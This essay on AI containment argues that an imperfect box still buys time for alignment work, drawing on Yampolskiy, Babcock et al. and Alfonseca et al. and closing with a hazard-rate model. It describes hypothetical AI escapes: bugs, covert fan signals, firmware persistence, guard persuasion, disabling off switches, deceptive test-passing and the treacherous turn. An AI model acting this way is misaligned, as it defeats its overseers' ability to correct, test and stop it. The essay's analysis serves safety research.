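# Containing an AI to Buy Time: The Case for Confinement That May Eventually Fail

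## What it means to contain an AI for a limited time

Containment, also called confinement or boxing, means restricting what an AI system can reach, change or communicate, whatever its goals are. The measures mostly come from ordinary computer security: a machine with no network connection, a program that runs inside a simulated computer, a narrow channel through which the system may answer questions. Alignment, the other broad approach to AI safety, works on the system itself. An aligned AI has goals and behavior that people can accept, so it would be safe without a container. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes much the same division between "capability control methods" and "motivation selection methods".

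On the time-buying view, a container that eventually fails can still be worth building if people use the time before it fails to find faults, correct designs and make progress on alignment. The hard case is superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Confinement looks like the obvious precaution because the makers of such a system could hardly expect to outwit it if it had harmful goals. Many writers argue that it would escape sooner or later, and some conclude that the container isn't worth building, which the time-buying view disputes.

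### A game-playing AI in a container

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) imagine an AI that is as capable as one of the smartest humans and learns to play Super Mario Brothers. Its only objective is a high score. The game runs on a server, inside software that imitates a games console, and the developers expect the AI to interact only with the game.

The AI has no reason to respect these limits, or even to recognize them as limits, so it could break them without malice. Human players have already found bugs in such games that let them skip levels and even run their own code. An AI that explored thoroughly would find similar bugs and treat them as ordinary features of the world. It could use them to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion, the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field. If the surrounding software converts the score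 to a wider number format before passing it on, the AI could exploit further flaws to reach the server and set a much higher score. It would then have broken out twice and collected an enormous reward each time. It might go on to discover the internet and find other games of Mario there with low scores.

A container for this AI would cut the server off from any network. It would include a log that the AI cannot edit and a tripwire, which is an automatic check that halts the program when it reaches a part of the machine it isn't supposed to access. After each run, the developers could restore the hardware to a clean state. When the AI first breaks out of the game into the software around it, it sets off the tripwire. The developers then read the log, fix the bug, wipe the machine and start again. The AI has escaped, in the sense that it acted outside the limits set for it, and the developers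 have lost an afternoon of work.

An escape is unrecovered if it does irreversible harm before anyone notices and reverses it. Arguments about containment often use "escape" both for any breach and for an unrecovered one, which makes every breach sound irreversible. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) avoids this by defining containment by its outcome, as any measure that keeps a superintelligence from "gaining decisive strategic advantage", roughly a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. By that definition, the Mario AI did not defeat its containment, because it never gained such a lead.

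### The objection, step by step

Set out as an argument, the uncontainability objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence will eventually escape from any container.
2. A safeguard that eventually fails is worthless.
3. So containing a superintelligence is worthless.

The argument is valid, and the case for eventual escape is fairly strong. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) gathers arguments and evidence from several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues for its title's claim from computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot work out. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy searched a public database of software flaws for the main products that isolate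 untrusted programs. Every major product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think that any of them would ever withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. The people guarding the AI are also a weak point. *AI Boxing (Containment)* (Bloom and Multicore) reports role-plays in which a person posing as the AI often talked the guard into letting it out.

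All of this is consistent with the time-buying view that a safeguard can be worth having even if it eventually fails. That is plainly true, and few people deny it outright. A fire door rated for thirty minutes will burn through in a long enough fire, but people still install it because thirty minutes is enough to empty most buildings.

Containing a superintelligence for ten years instead of ten minutes can change the outcome if what people do in that time affects what gets out, or whether anything does. The all-or-nothing framing, in which containment counts only if it holds forever, has some appeal for AI because the potential loss is so large. If an escaped superintelligence causes a permanent catastrophe, the world seems to end up in the same place however long the system was held.

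The claim that confinement eventually fails also assumes that people keep the AI running. The evidence suggests that a superintelligence would escape if it ran in a container for long enough, but people might switch it off first or replace it with a safer system. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues hope for a system that learns what people value and acts on it, and that helps its makers find and fix its bugs, or at least does not resist them. They write that such a system would not need a container. The container therefore only has to hold until the work that makes it unnecessary is done, which is a much weaker requirement than holding forever.

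Calling containment that may eventually fail "worthless" also ignores the alternative. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* deals with oracles, confined AIs that can only answer questions. The paper grants that oracles are "not particularly safe", because their answers can still manipulate people, but rates them "strictly safer than general AIs". A developer choosing between designs needs that comparison. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, superintelligence containment can fail in two ways: the AI escapes, or the project never used any containment. A developer who drops containment because it may eventually fail therefore accepts a certain failure at the start in place of a possible one later.

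### How containment became a temporary measure

Few of the writers who shaped this debate thought a container would hold a superintelligence permanently. The main change in their thinking between the 1990s and the 2010s was about what a container is for.

Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". Babcock and colleagues added "in the long run" when they cited this line in 2017. Vinge did not qualify it that way in either the symposium paper or the slightly changed magazine version, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*.

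The difference matters because his thought experiment concerns the very short run. Imagine, he writes, that you are locked in your house with limited data access to masters who think a million times slower than you do. Given some years of your own time, you would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free. At that ratio, a year inside takes about 32 seconds outside, so five years of planning would take less than three minutes. If this is right, a container delays escape by only a few minutes. However, an AI may need only minutes to plan its escape, but the plan works through advice, which its masters read, argue about and act on at their own speed. They can also decide how fast the AI's computer runs.

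In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers posed the problem of a "leakproof" singularity, the singularity being a runaway growth of machine intelligence. The idea is to let AI systems develop inside a virtual world from which nothing can leak, observe them there, and release them only if they prove benign. A perfectly leakproof world would be useless because nobody could observe the AI inside it. Any observation lets out information, which an AI that understood its observers could use to influence them. A full superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. The prospects are better with the weaker systems that come before it, and an imperfect virtual world could give people at least an initial, limited period to inspect these systems without handing over control.

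In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that it "might delay potential negative effect" from the singularity while people benefit from the superintelligence. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he says more explicitly that he thinks long-term secure confinement is unlikely. Leaks can take odd forms, he notes, such as an AI sending Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He still hopes that such a protocol will give researchers "a little more time to find a permanent and satisfactory solution". Yampolskiy also argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, so at least one prominent defender of the objection's first premise rejects its conclusion.

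Bostrom's book treats containment as a supplement to work on an AI's goals. According to a blog summary of its twelfth chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), the reason to try to give an AI acceptable values is that capability control is temporary. Shortform's *How to Control AI*, a guide to the book, reports Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence would eventually get around any limit, but adds that imposing limits is still not a waste of time. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) similarly notes that confinement is considered a low-quality solution to AI safety, but argues that as an additional measure it can stop some treacherous AIs, which are systems that behave well only until they see a chance not to.

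Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety" but "a tool to enable testing and development" of systems with sturdier safety properties. They argue that developers are very unlikely to get such properties right on the first try, a common problem in software engineering, so they need somewhere to try again.

### What the view needs

A temporary container is worth having only if certain things are true of it and of the people who run it. There are four.

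1. The barrier holds for a useful time. How long that is depends on the job. A one-day test needs a barrier that lasts a day, while research on alignment may need years. The barrier also has to hold against a system that turns out stronger than its makers expected, since finding out how strong it is was the point of the test.
2. People notice failures. An AI that can tamper with its own logs can hide a breach, so what a programmer sees on inspecting the system has to be the computation that really took place. Babcock and colleagues, in the 2016 paper, also want tripwires that the AI can neither remove nor examine in detail.
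3. People can reverse some of the failures. In the Mario example they wipe the machine. That stops working if the AI has managed to rewrite the firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, where a hidden copy could survive the wipe. Disconnecting the machine from the internet does nothing about this.
4. The time goes into something that lasts. A corrected design or an alignment method that works on the next system keeps its value after the container has failed. A stack of test reports that nobody acts on does not.

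People who expect the barrier to fail eventually, but don't know when, can't count on finishing the work first, which makes it more important to notice and reverse failures. However, Babcock and colleagues warn in their 2017 guidelines that many of the predicted scenarios "do not allow second chances" once a dangerous AI is loose in the world. The recoverable failures are therefore mainly partial ones, where the AI has got through one barrier but others still stand. For this reason, they propose defense in depth, which means using several different barriers so that the failure of one does not mean the failure of all.

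The four needs also conflict with each other. Babcock and colleagues sort containment mechanisms by how much they burden the developer. Light ones are about as much trouble as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably hurt performance or slow development, and heavy ones severely hinder the work. Letting an AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions is heavy containment. In their view, it would effectively stop the AI from talking its way out, but it would also make the AI much harder to study. The barrier that holds longest may therefore leave people least able to use the extra time. Competitive projects may also refuse to use heavy measures.

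### When the objection would be decisive

There are two situations in which the objection wins outright.

Temporary containment has no value when escape is almost immediate, unnoticed and irreversible. Vinge's prisoner comes close to this if its masters are gullible and quick to act. If the escape lacks any one of the three features, containment has some value. An escape within the first hour that sets off an alarm and ends with the machine being wiped exposes a flaw with little harm done. If an irreversible escape happens after twenty years, people could have used that time to address the danger.

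In the other, developers learn nothing during the contained period, even though the barrier may hold. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even when the test is for a property it lacks. If it passes every time, its developers collect years of clean results but know no more about it than on the first day, or even less, because they now trust it. The delay still has some value for the people who live through those years, but it does not give anyone the better chances afterwards that the time-buying view promises. Babcock and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may not be safe to run.

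Which situation is closer to reality depends a good deal on how fast AI systems improve. Babcock and colleagues distinguish a soft takeoff, in which capability rises gradually and people can learn about it by experiment, from a hard takeoff, in which it rises sharply after some critical point, perhaps because the AI has become good at improving itself. In a soft takeoff, any early failures of the container would involve systems still weak enough to catch, and developers would have time to repair it after each one. In a hard takeoff, a container that easily held the AI in one test could be unable to hold it by the next.

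## What the proofs that a superintelligence cannot be contained establish

The uncontainability objection depends on the premise that a superintelligence would eventually escape from any container. Most of the support for this premise is practical: isolation software has bugs, and guards give in to persuasion. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) instead gives a mathematical proof that no single procedure can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. The proof is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title, which nearly states the premise. The proof does not show that a particular system will escape from a particular box, and it has no bearing on when that would happen.

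### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which kind you have. Take a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether this program ever halts.

The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program would halt on that input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer about this program would be wrong.

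Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure answers every instance of it correctly. Many instances may still be easy. For example, a program that adds two numbers and prints the result obviously halts.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one whose program, R, takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output, R(D). R must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Such a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. They assume that someone else has already defined harm precisely, which makes the result stronger because the test for harm fails even with a perfect definition.

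Containment in this sense needs two procedures. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D harms humans and "false" if it doesn't. Control(R, D) consults Harm and then blocks or allows the run. Control is only as good as Harm, so the proof is about Harm. Its method is standard in theoretical computer science, as Alfonseca told the technology site Motherboard: "You prove that a problem can be reduced to another one". Here the halting problem reduces to the problem of detecting harm:

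1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It runs T on I, and then it does something that harms humans and takes a finite time.
3. Running T on I harms nobody by itself, and HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if T halts. So HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I.
4. Suppose that Harm works for every program. Apply it to HaltHarm. If it returns "true", T halts on I, and if it returns "false", T runs forever.
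5. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such procedure.

If T is the Goldbach program, for example, a working harm test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

The same argument applies to properties other than harm and to programs other than a superintelligence. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a recent restatement of the impossibility case, reproduces the standard proof, which uses the same trick of running T first and showing the property afterwards. The theorem applies equally to phone apps, as Alfonseca and colleagues accept. They write that nobody can prove that opening an app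 won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that this "practical safety" extends to superintelligence, but add that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

The theorem also bears on the decision to release an AI, and has little to do with escape. Containment here means testing for harm and blocking only what fails the test, and the proof doesn't model physical barriers, an attacker or the passage of time. Step 3 even relies on isolation, because running T is harmless only if T is cut off from the outside world. Alfonseca and colleagues set up the problem by supposing that people have already contained an AI perfectly and are testing it to decide whether to let it out. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust any test that is supposed to clear every possible system. An AI sealed in a metal cage with no way to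 communicate would not count as "contained" by their definition, because the cage blocks its harmless actions too. Alfonseca and colleagues headed this part "Containment is incomputable" in their 2016 preprint, but by 2021 they had changed it to "Total containment is incomputable", which is closer to what they prove.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a different objection to the definition. A program can leak a secret without outputting it, for instance by writing it to memory that somebody is watching and then erasing it. Whether a machine is contained then depends on how it computes as well as on what it computes, and Rice's theorem covers only what it computes. Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable is still an open question, although he suspects it is not. His suspicion looks right, because the HaltHarm construction does not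 need Rice's theorem and seems to carry over to his definition. The program would run T in a way that leaks nothing and then output the secret.

### Every program, or the one in the box

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, mainly argues that the theorem is about all possible programs, while people who run a container want to know about the system they have built. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to judge, and engineers can sometimes prove that software as large as an operating system correctly implements its design.

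Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They assume that a superintelligence is complex enough to simulate any program on any input, so judging it means judging all of them. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that one that did would hardly look intelligent. A person with pencil and paper can also, in principle, work through any program, but nobody concludes from this that human behavior is unpredictable in principle. CSER's point seems right insofar as being able to run every program is different from running them. This doesn't make a superintelligence easy to predict, and CSER grants that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

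Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem as an illustration, and it shows that particular cases can be solved even when the general problem cannot. A busy beaver is the Turing machine of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. No general procedure can recognize busy beavers, but people can settle the question for a given size, using methods that must become more complex without limit as the size grows. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the five-state case was open. The best known machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state machine runs longer than that and then halts. Alfonseca and colleagues draw a different lesson, that a superintelligence with vastly more states would be much harder to analyze than these tiny machines. That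 is plausible, but it rests on the difficulty of the analysis and not on undecidability.

Yampolskiy gives a more practical answer in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of his 2022 paper on the subject. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that we would be "toast" if we had to control an intelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that we get to design the machine ourselves. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but doubts that this will happen in practice. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference may draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, he puts the chance that they build the first general AI at about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of an "arbitrary" AI.

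The numbers are rough, and attendance at a workshop is a weak guide to who will build what. The larger problem is that the meaning of "arbitrary" has changed. A system whose makers gave little thought to safety is still one particular program, and they can inspect it, restrict it and watch it run. However, Fox notes that many deep-learning models are already black boxes, and he worries that more powerful ones may be so opaque that they might as well have come from outer space. Such systems would be hard to verify in advance, which is a reason to contain them while people study them.

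### A filter that may refuse safe programs

The proofs require control to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds. A filter that blocks everything never lets a harmful program through. A slightly more useful filter approves only programs that somebody has proved harmless.

Such a filter must also reject some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which builds on the construction by Alfonseca and colleagues, states this limit in its title. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice people will face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when they judge whether a machine is harmful. The theorem does not determine the kind of error, so a sufficiently cautious filter can limit its errors to rejecting safe programs. This may sacrifice much of a superintelligence's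 usefulness. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty.

A filter can also check each answer instead of the whole program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a judge program examines every output before it leaves. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge accepts. As long as the AI always finishes its computation, no unacceptable output gets out, whatever the AI is like inside. The safeguard makes the system slower and sometimes less accurate. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that most of the difficulty lies in writing the judge. For a superintelligence, the judge would have to recognize subtly manipulative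 advice, which is very hard, though not because of the halting problem.

### A run with a time limit

No general method can decide whether HaltHarm will ever do harm, but we can find out whether it does harm in its first million steps by removing the harmful instruction, running the program for a million steps, and checking whether it reaches the point where that instruction was. Suppose, for example, that the Goldbach program checks a million even numbers per second and harms somebody if it ever finds a counterexample. In its first hour, it checks 3.6 billion even numbers. Mathematicians have checked far more than that without finding a counterexample, so the program is harmless for that hour, even though nobody knows whether it is harmless forever.

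Melo and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, people could in principle test all 2^L possible inputs. But a 300-bit input, about 38 characters of plain text, would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The problem is therefore decidable, but brute force can't solve it in practice. The halting problem is also strictly decidable for real computers, because their memory is finite, but the checking would need a far larger computer.

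Undecidability can return when a network runs in a loop, as it does when developers turn a language model into an agent that keeps choosing its next action. The loop may never end, even though each step does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The journal version of their paper is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but they note in the preprint that a halting machine need not be aligned, so the limit only makes it possible in principle to check whether it is.

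A temporary container can impose a limit of this kind because its operators choose how long a run lasts, but the counter has to be out of the AI's reach. A time limit doesn't prevent later harm from something the AI produced during the run, such as persuasive advice that people act on a month afterwards.

### "Every box fails" and "every box fails too soon"

Even if every box eventually fails, boxes are useless only if each one fails before people finish the work they built it for. A box built for a one-day test has served its purpose even if it fails forty years later.

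The mistake is easier to miss in words, because "every box fails at some time" can suggest either of two things:

- For every box, there is a time by which it has failed.
- There is a time by which every box has failed.

Inferring the second sentence from the first is a fallacy that logicians call a quantifier shift. If engineers could build a box that lasts one year, another that lasts two, and so on without limit, each box would eventually fail, but there would be no date by which all of them had failed. Even if there were such a date, it would matter only if it came before the work was done.

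Alfonseca and colleagues prove that for every harm test there is some program that it gets wrong. Popular readings of the theorem make a similar mistake when they take this to mean that there is a single program that every test gets wrong. For a single program on a single input, the correct answer is either yes or no. A test that always answers yes and a test that always answers no therefore can't both be wrong about it, although people may have no way of knowing which is right. So the theorem cannot show that any particular AI defeats all possible checks.

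The theorem also doesn't establish that every box eventually fails. Eventual failure would follow if the hazard rate, the chance of failure per unit of time, always stayed above some positive level. Whether it does is an engineering question, and a low enough rate could leave decades for the work that containment is meant to allow time for.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works "only for arbitrary programs". He relies instead on several arguments that together are harder to answer than the theorem. He considers a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks people will eventually have to face this hardest case. To stay in control of it, people would have to predict what it will do, understand its explanations, verify its code, secure every route out and keep the ability to switch it off. He gives a separate reason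 to expect failure at each of these, so answering one argument does not answer the others. The guards have to close every opening because the AI needs only one, and every new safeguard adds software with its own flaws. He says that people who think control is possible have offered opinions but no proof.

Many of Yampolskiy's arguments concern control that is permanent or certain. He concludes that less intelligent agents "can't permanently control" more intelligent ones, and if a security system has not failed yet, he advises, "just wait longer". He also argues that proofs of safety may contain undetected errors, and that an AI whose values match ours today may drift away from them later. All of this could be true of a container that holds for twenty years. He calls the family of methods that includes boxing "at best temporary safety measures", which a defender of confinement to buy time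 can accept. He also argues that an AI cannot obey the order "Disobey!", but this paradox is about commands, and confinement can work whether or not the AI obeys them.

He adopts the all-or-nothing framing when he turns from the arguments to the stakes, writing that where humanity's existence is at risk, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet he ends by saying that people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts", and that this is much better than doing nothing. The two statements are hard to reconcile if "safer" includes a lower chance of catastrophe or a later one.

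Other arguments of his have no clock in them. If they work at all, they work on the first day.

One argument is that people cannot predict a superintelligence. Yampolskiy argues that anyone who could foresee all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This is a problem for guards who need to anticipate an attack, but a container can work without predicting the AI's choices if it limits the AI's options. A beginner cannot predict a chess champion's next move but knows that it will be legal. The comparison fails if the AI finds moves that its guards did not know were possible, such as exploiting an unknown bug or sending a radio signal from its own circuits.

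He also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is, which leads to an endless series of ever smarter controllers. He draws on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's result in control theory that a good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. This argument is a strong objection to steering a superintelligence through open-ended work in the world, but a weaker one to confining it to a narrow channel, because an AI that can only answer yes or no has two possible outputs at each step, however clever it is. A temporary container therefore has to keep the AI's options few, and this protection weakens as people give the AI more to do.

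The argument about the off switch is a more direct threat to the case for temporary confinement. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and Yampolskiy expects an advanced one to disable the switch or stop the people who could use it. If it can do this early, the operators cannot enforce a time limit. The argument assumes that the AI can reach the switch or the person beside it, which the barrier is supposed to prevent. But the argument does rule out any container whose shutdown depends on the AI's cooperation.

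Yampolskiy's most damaging argument may be the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it sees a chance to escape, because this argument applies even if the barrier holds. He also thinks that people could not fully understand a superintelligence's reasoning even if they could see all of it. If both points hold completely, the operators learn little about the system, though they could still use the time to research other systems or decide not to release this one. But Yampolskiy's argument does not show that the AI's deception would be perfect, and if the AI failed to hide everything, the operators would learn something about it.

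## How delay changes the odds: a model with numbers

The impossibility proofs don't establish how quickly a box fails. The simplest way to compare that speed with the speed of alignment work outside the box is to model which comes first, an unrecovered escape or an alignment method good enough to make the box unnecessary. The values in the worked example are illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate for a superintelligence.

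### A race between escape and alignment

Let L be the hazard rate of unrecovered escape, meaning the chance per year that one happens, given that none has happened yet. If L is constant, the chance that the box still holds after T years is e^(−LT), where e is about 2.718. With L at 0.1 a year, that chance is 90% after one year, 37% after ten and about 0.005% after a hundred. For any L above zero, the chance falls toward zero as T grows, and a smaller L only slows the fall. In this model, then, every such box fails if it runs for long enough, which is the first premise of the uncontainability objection.

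Now let M be the rate at which alignment arrives, also constant. For alignment to win at time t, neither event can have happened before t, which has probability exp(−(M + L)t). Alignment then has to arrive in the next instant, which contributes a factor of M. Summing over all times gives the chance that alignment comes first:

M / (M + L)

The result no longer depends on T, only on the ratio of the two rates. The odds in favor of alignment are M to L, so either halving the hazard or doubling the speed of the research doubles the odds.

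Suppose that M is 0.1 a year, which means that alignment takes ten years on average. Three boxes then compare as follows.

| Hazard rate L, per year | Average life of the box | Chance of holding 3 years | Chance of holding 100 years | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 55% | under 0.001% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 74% | 0.005% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 86% | 0.7% | 67% |

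The best of these boxes is twice as likely as the worst to last until alignment arrives. Under the all-or-nothing framing, they would all count as equally bad because all three fail in the long run.

The three-year column applies to work of fixed length, such as a test program that takes exactly three years. If alignment took exactly ten years, the chances of the boxes lasting long enough would be only 14%, 37% and 61%. For work this long, the race formula gives higher odds because it allows for early breakthroughs. With M at 0.1, alignment has a 26% chance of arriving within three years if no escape interrupts the work. Research that has to pass through many steps in order is less likely to produce early breakthroughs, so the formula is probably too optimistic for that kind of research.

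### When the hazard changes over time

A constant hazard is a convenient assumption but probably a bad one. If the hazard changes over time, LT is replaced by the cumulative hazard H, the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the chance of survival is exp(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same formula in an economic model of frontier AI development, where the hazard is an irreversible loss of human control.

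Suppose the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and doubles every four months, which is close to the pace of growth in some recent measurements of AI capability. After two years it has doubled six times, to 3.2 a year. The cumulative hazard is about 1.51, so the box has a 22% chance of lasting the two years, compared with 90% if the hazard had stayed at 0.05.

Halving the starting hazard helps much less when the hazard is rising than when it is constant. It raises two-year survival to 47%, but it delays each level of danger by only four months, the time the hazard takes to double. The box's median life rises from about 20 months to about 23, whereas halving a constant hazard would have raised it from 14 years to 28. With M at 0.1, halving a constant hazard of 0.05 raises alignment's chance of coming first from 67% to 80%, but halving the start of the rising hazard raises it only from 14% to 17%.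 Even a starting hazard a thousand times lower delays the danger by only ten doublings, or 40 months.

Slowing the growth is more effective. If the hazard doubled every eight months instead of every four, two-year survival would be 71%, even with the same starting hazard. The growth might also stop. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the danger of extinction in an economy run by advanced AI, includes a version of its model in which the hazard rises toward a ceiling. If the escape hazard stopped growing after a year, at 0.4, two-year survival would be 57%.

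The hazard can also fall, for instance if the AI stays the same while its operators repair each flaw they find. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and halves every year. The cumulative hazard then never exceeds about 0.144, however long the AI is confined, and the chance that confinement never fails is about 87%. Eventual failure is certain only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit, which it may not do even if the hazard is always above zero.

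Even then, failure may be very far away. If the hazard after t years is 0.1/(1 + t), the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the box is sure to fail eventually, but its median life is 1,023 years.

In Gan's model, the hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge grows. The model covers a "takeoff" from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the hazard doubles about eight times, from 0.0047 a month to 1.20. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

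By contrast, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year of it leaves about 36%. For the box whose hazard doubles every four months, research at this rate would stretch the doubling time to about eight months, so the hazard would still grow. Gan chose the 8.3% figure to match a judgment rather than a measurement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had judged that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff from 75% to 40%. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), uses the same value, so it is not an independent check.

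### Holding every time and escaping once

People often say that containment must hold every time because a single escape is enough to defeat it, and the arithmetic supports this. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, a box has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Gan similarly writes that the longer an AI model is in use, "the more chances it has" to act against its developers' intentions. The race model already includes this effect, since exp(−LT) is the product of the chances of holding in each moment up to T.

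However, the saying omits that alignment also has to succeed only once. The box must hold every time only until then. This is why, under the formula, the best box in the table has a 67% chance of holding long enough, even though it has almost no chance of holding for a century.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If the AI has failed 100 times because the box has no flaw it can find, the next 400 attempts add little danger, but they add a lot if the AI learns something from each failure or if its developers keep making it more capable.

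A single escape defeats confinement only if people don't catch it in time. The hazard L is therefore the rate of escapes of any kind multiplied by the share that people don't catch in time. A leaky box with ten escapes a year, of which its operators miss 1%, has an L of 0.1. A tighter box that the AI escapes only once every five years on average, but with nobody watching, has an L of 0.2. The leaky box has half the hazard even though the AI escapes from it fifty times as often. Over three years, its operators should expect about thirty escapes and have a 74% chance of recovering from all of them.

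To escape through several barriers, the AI has to get past every one unnoticed. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a forum post about how to study a boxed AI, counts an escape only when the AI has breached all the failsafes "before the team notices". If each of four barriers has an even chance of exposing the AI as it passes, it gets through all four unseen about 6% of the time. This again assumes that the barriers are independent, which would not hold if all four shared a flaw.

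Both factors of L can grow as the AI improves, since a more capable system may escape more often and hide its escapes better. If each factor doubles every eight months, L doubles every four months.

### When a stricter box slows the research

So far L and M have varied independently, but strict containment also makes an AI harder to study, so one decision often changes both. The forum post on boxed AI applies this trade-off to each information channel between the researchers and the AI, such as a tool for looking at the AI's internal workings. According to the post, a channel that helps the researchers align the AI also gives it a way to manipulate them.

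In the race formula, opening a channel improves the odds if it raises M by a larger proportion than it raises L. If both start at 0.1, alignment has a 50% chance. A channel that raises M to 0.15 and L to 0.12 increases this to 56%. A stricter box that halves L to 0.05 but cuts M to 0.04 lowers it from 50% to 44%. If sealing the box cuts L to 0.01 but stops the researchers from doing any useful work, M is zero and alignment has no chance.

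The post advises researchers to begin with tests that yield the most scientific value per bit of information, such as an automated test that returns a single percentage. They should move on to richer channels only while the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. The post suggests that for a sufficiently capable AI, the next step will often be to remove a researcher or a tool. It also warns against always aiming for "complete victory", because a guarantee that the AI isn't deceiving anyone might require so much information that getting it would be more dangerous than going without the guarantee.

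Nobody knows how much a given channel would change either rate, as the post largely concedes, but the rule still helps exclude the extremes. It counts against a box so strict that no research happens, and against an open connection that lets researchers learn little more than a narrow one would.

### What the time is worth if research goes nowhere

If M is zero, alignment never comes first, whatever L is. A better box then only postpones the escape.

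Gan gives a more detailed version of this condition for a pause in AI development. The net benefit of pausing for one more month is mA − w, where A is the hazard still to come, m is the fraction of it that a month of learning removes, and w is the hazard of staying with the current system for that month. At the start of the takeoff, a month of pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. By month 15.9 the net benefit is negative, because the current system is already dangerous and there is little future hazard left to reduce.

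If m is zero, a pause can only add danger, and how much it adds depends on when it comes. On Gan's numbers, a useless twelve-month pause at the very start would raise the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 76%, while a useless one-month pause just before the end would raise it to about 86%. In this model, containment is a way to lower w, which makes waiting less dangerous, but someone still has to raise m above zero.

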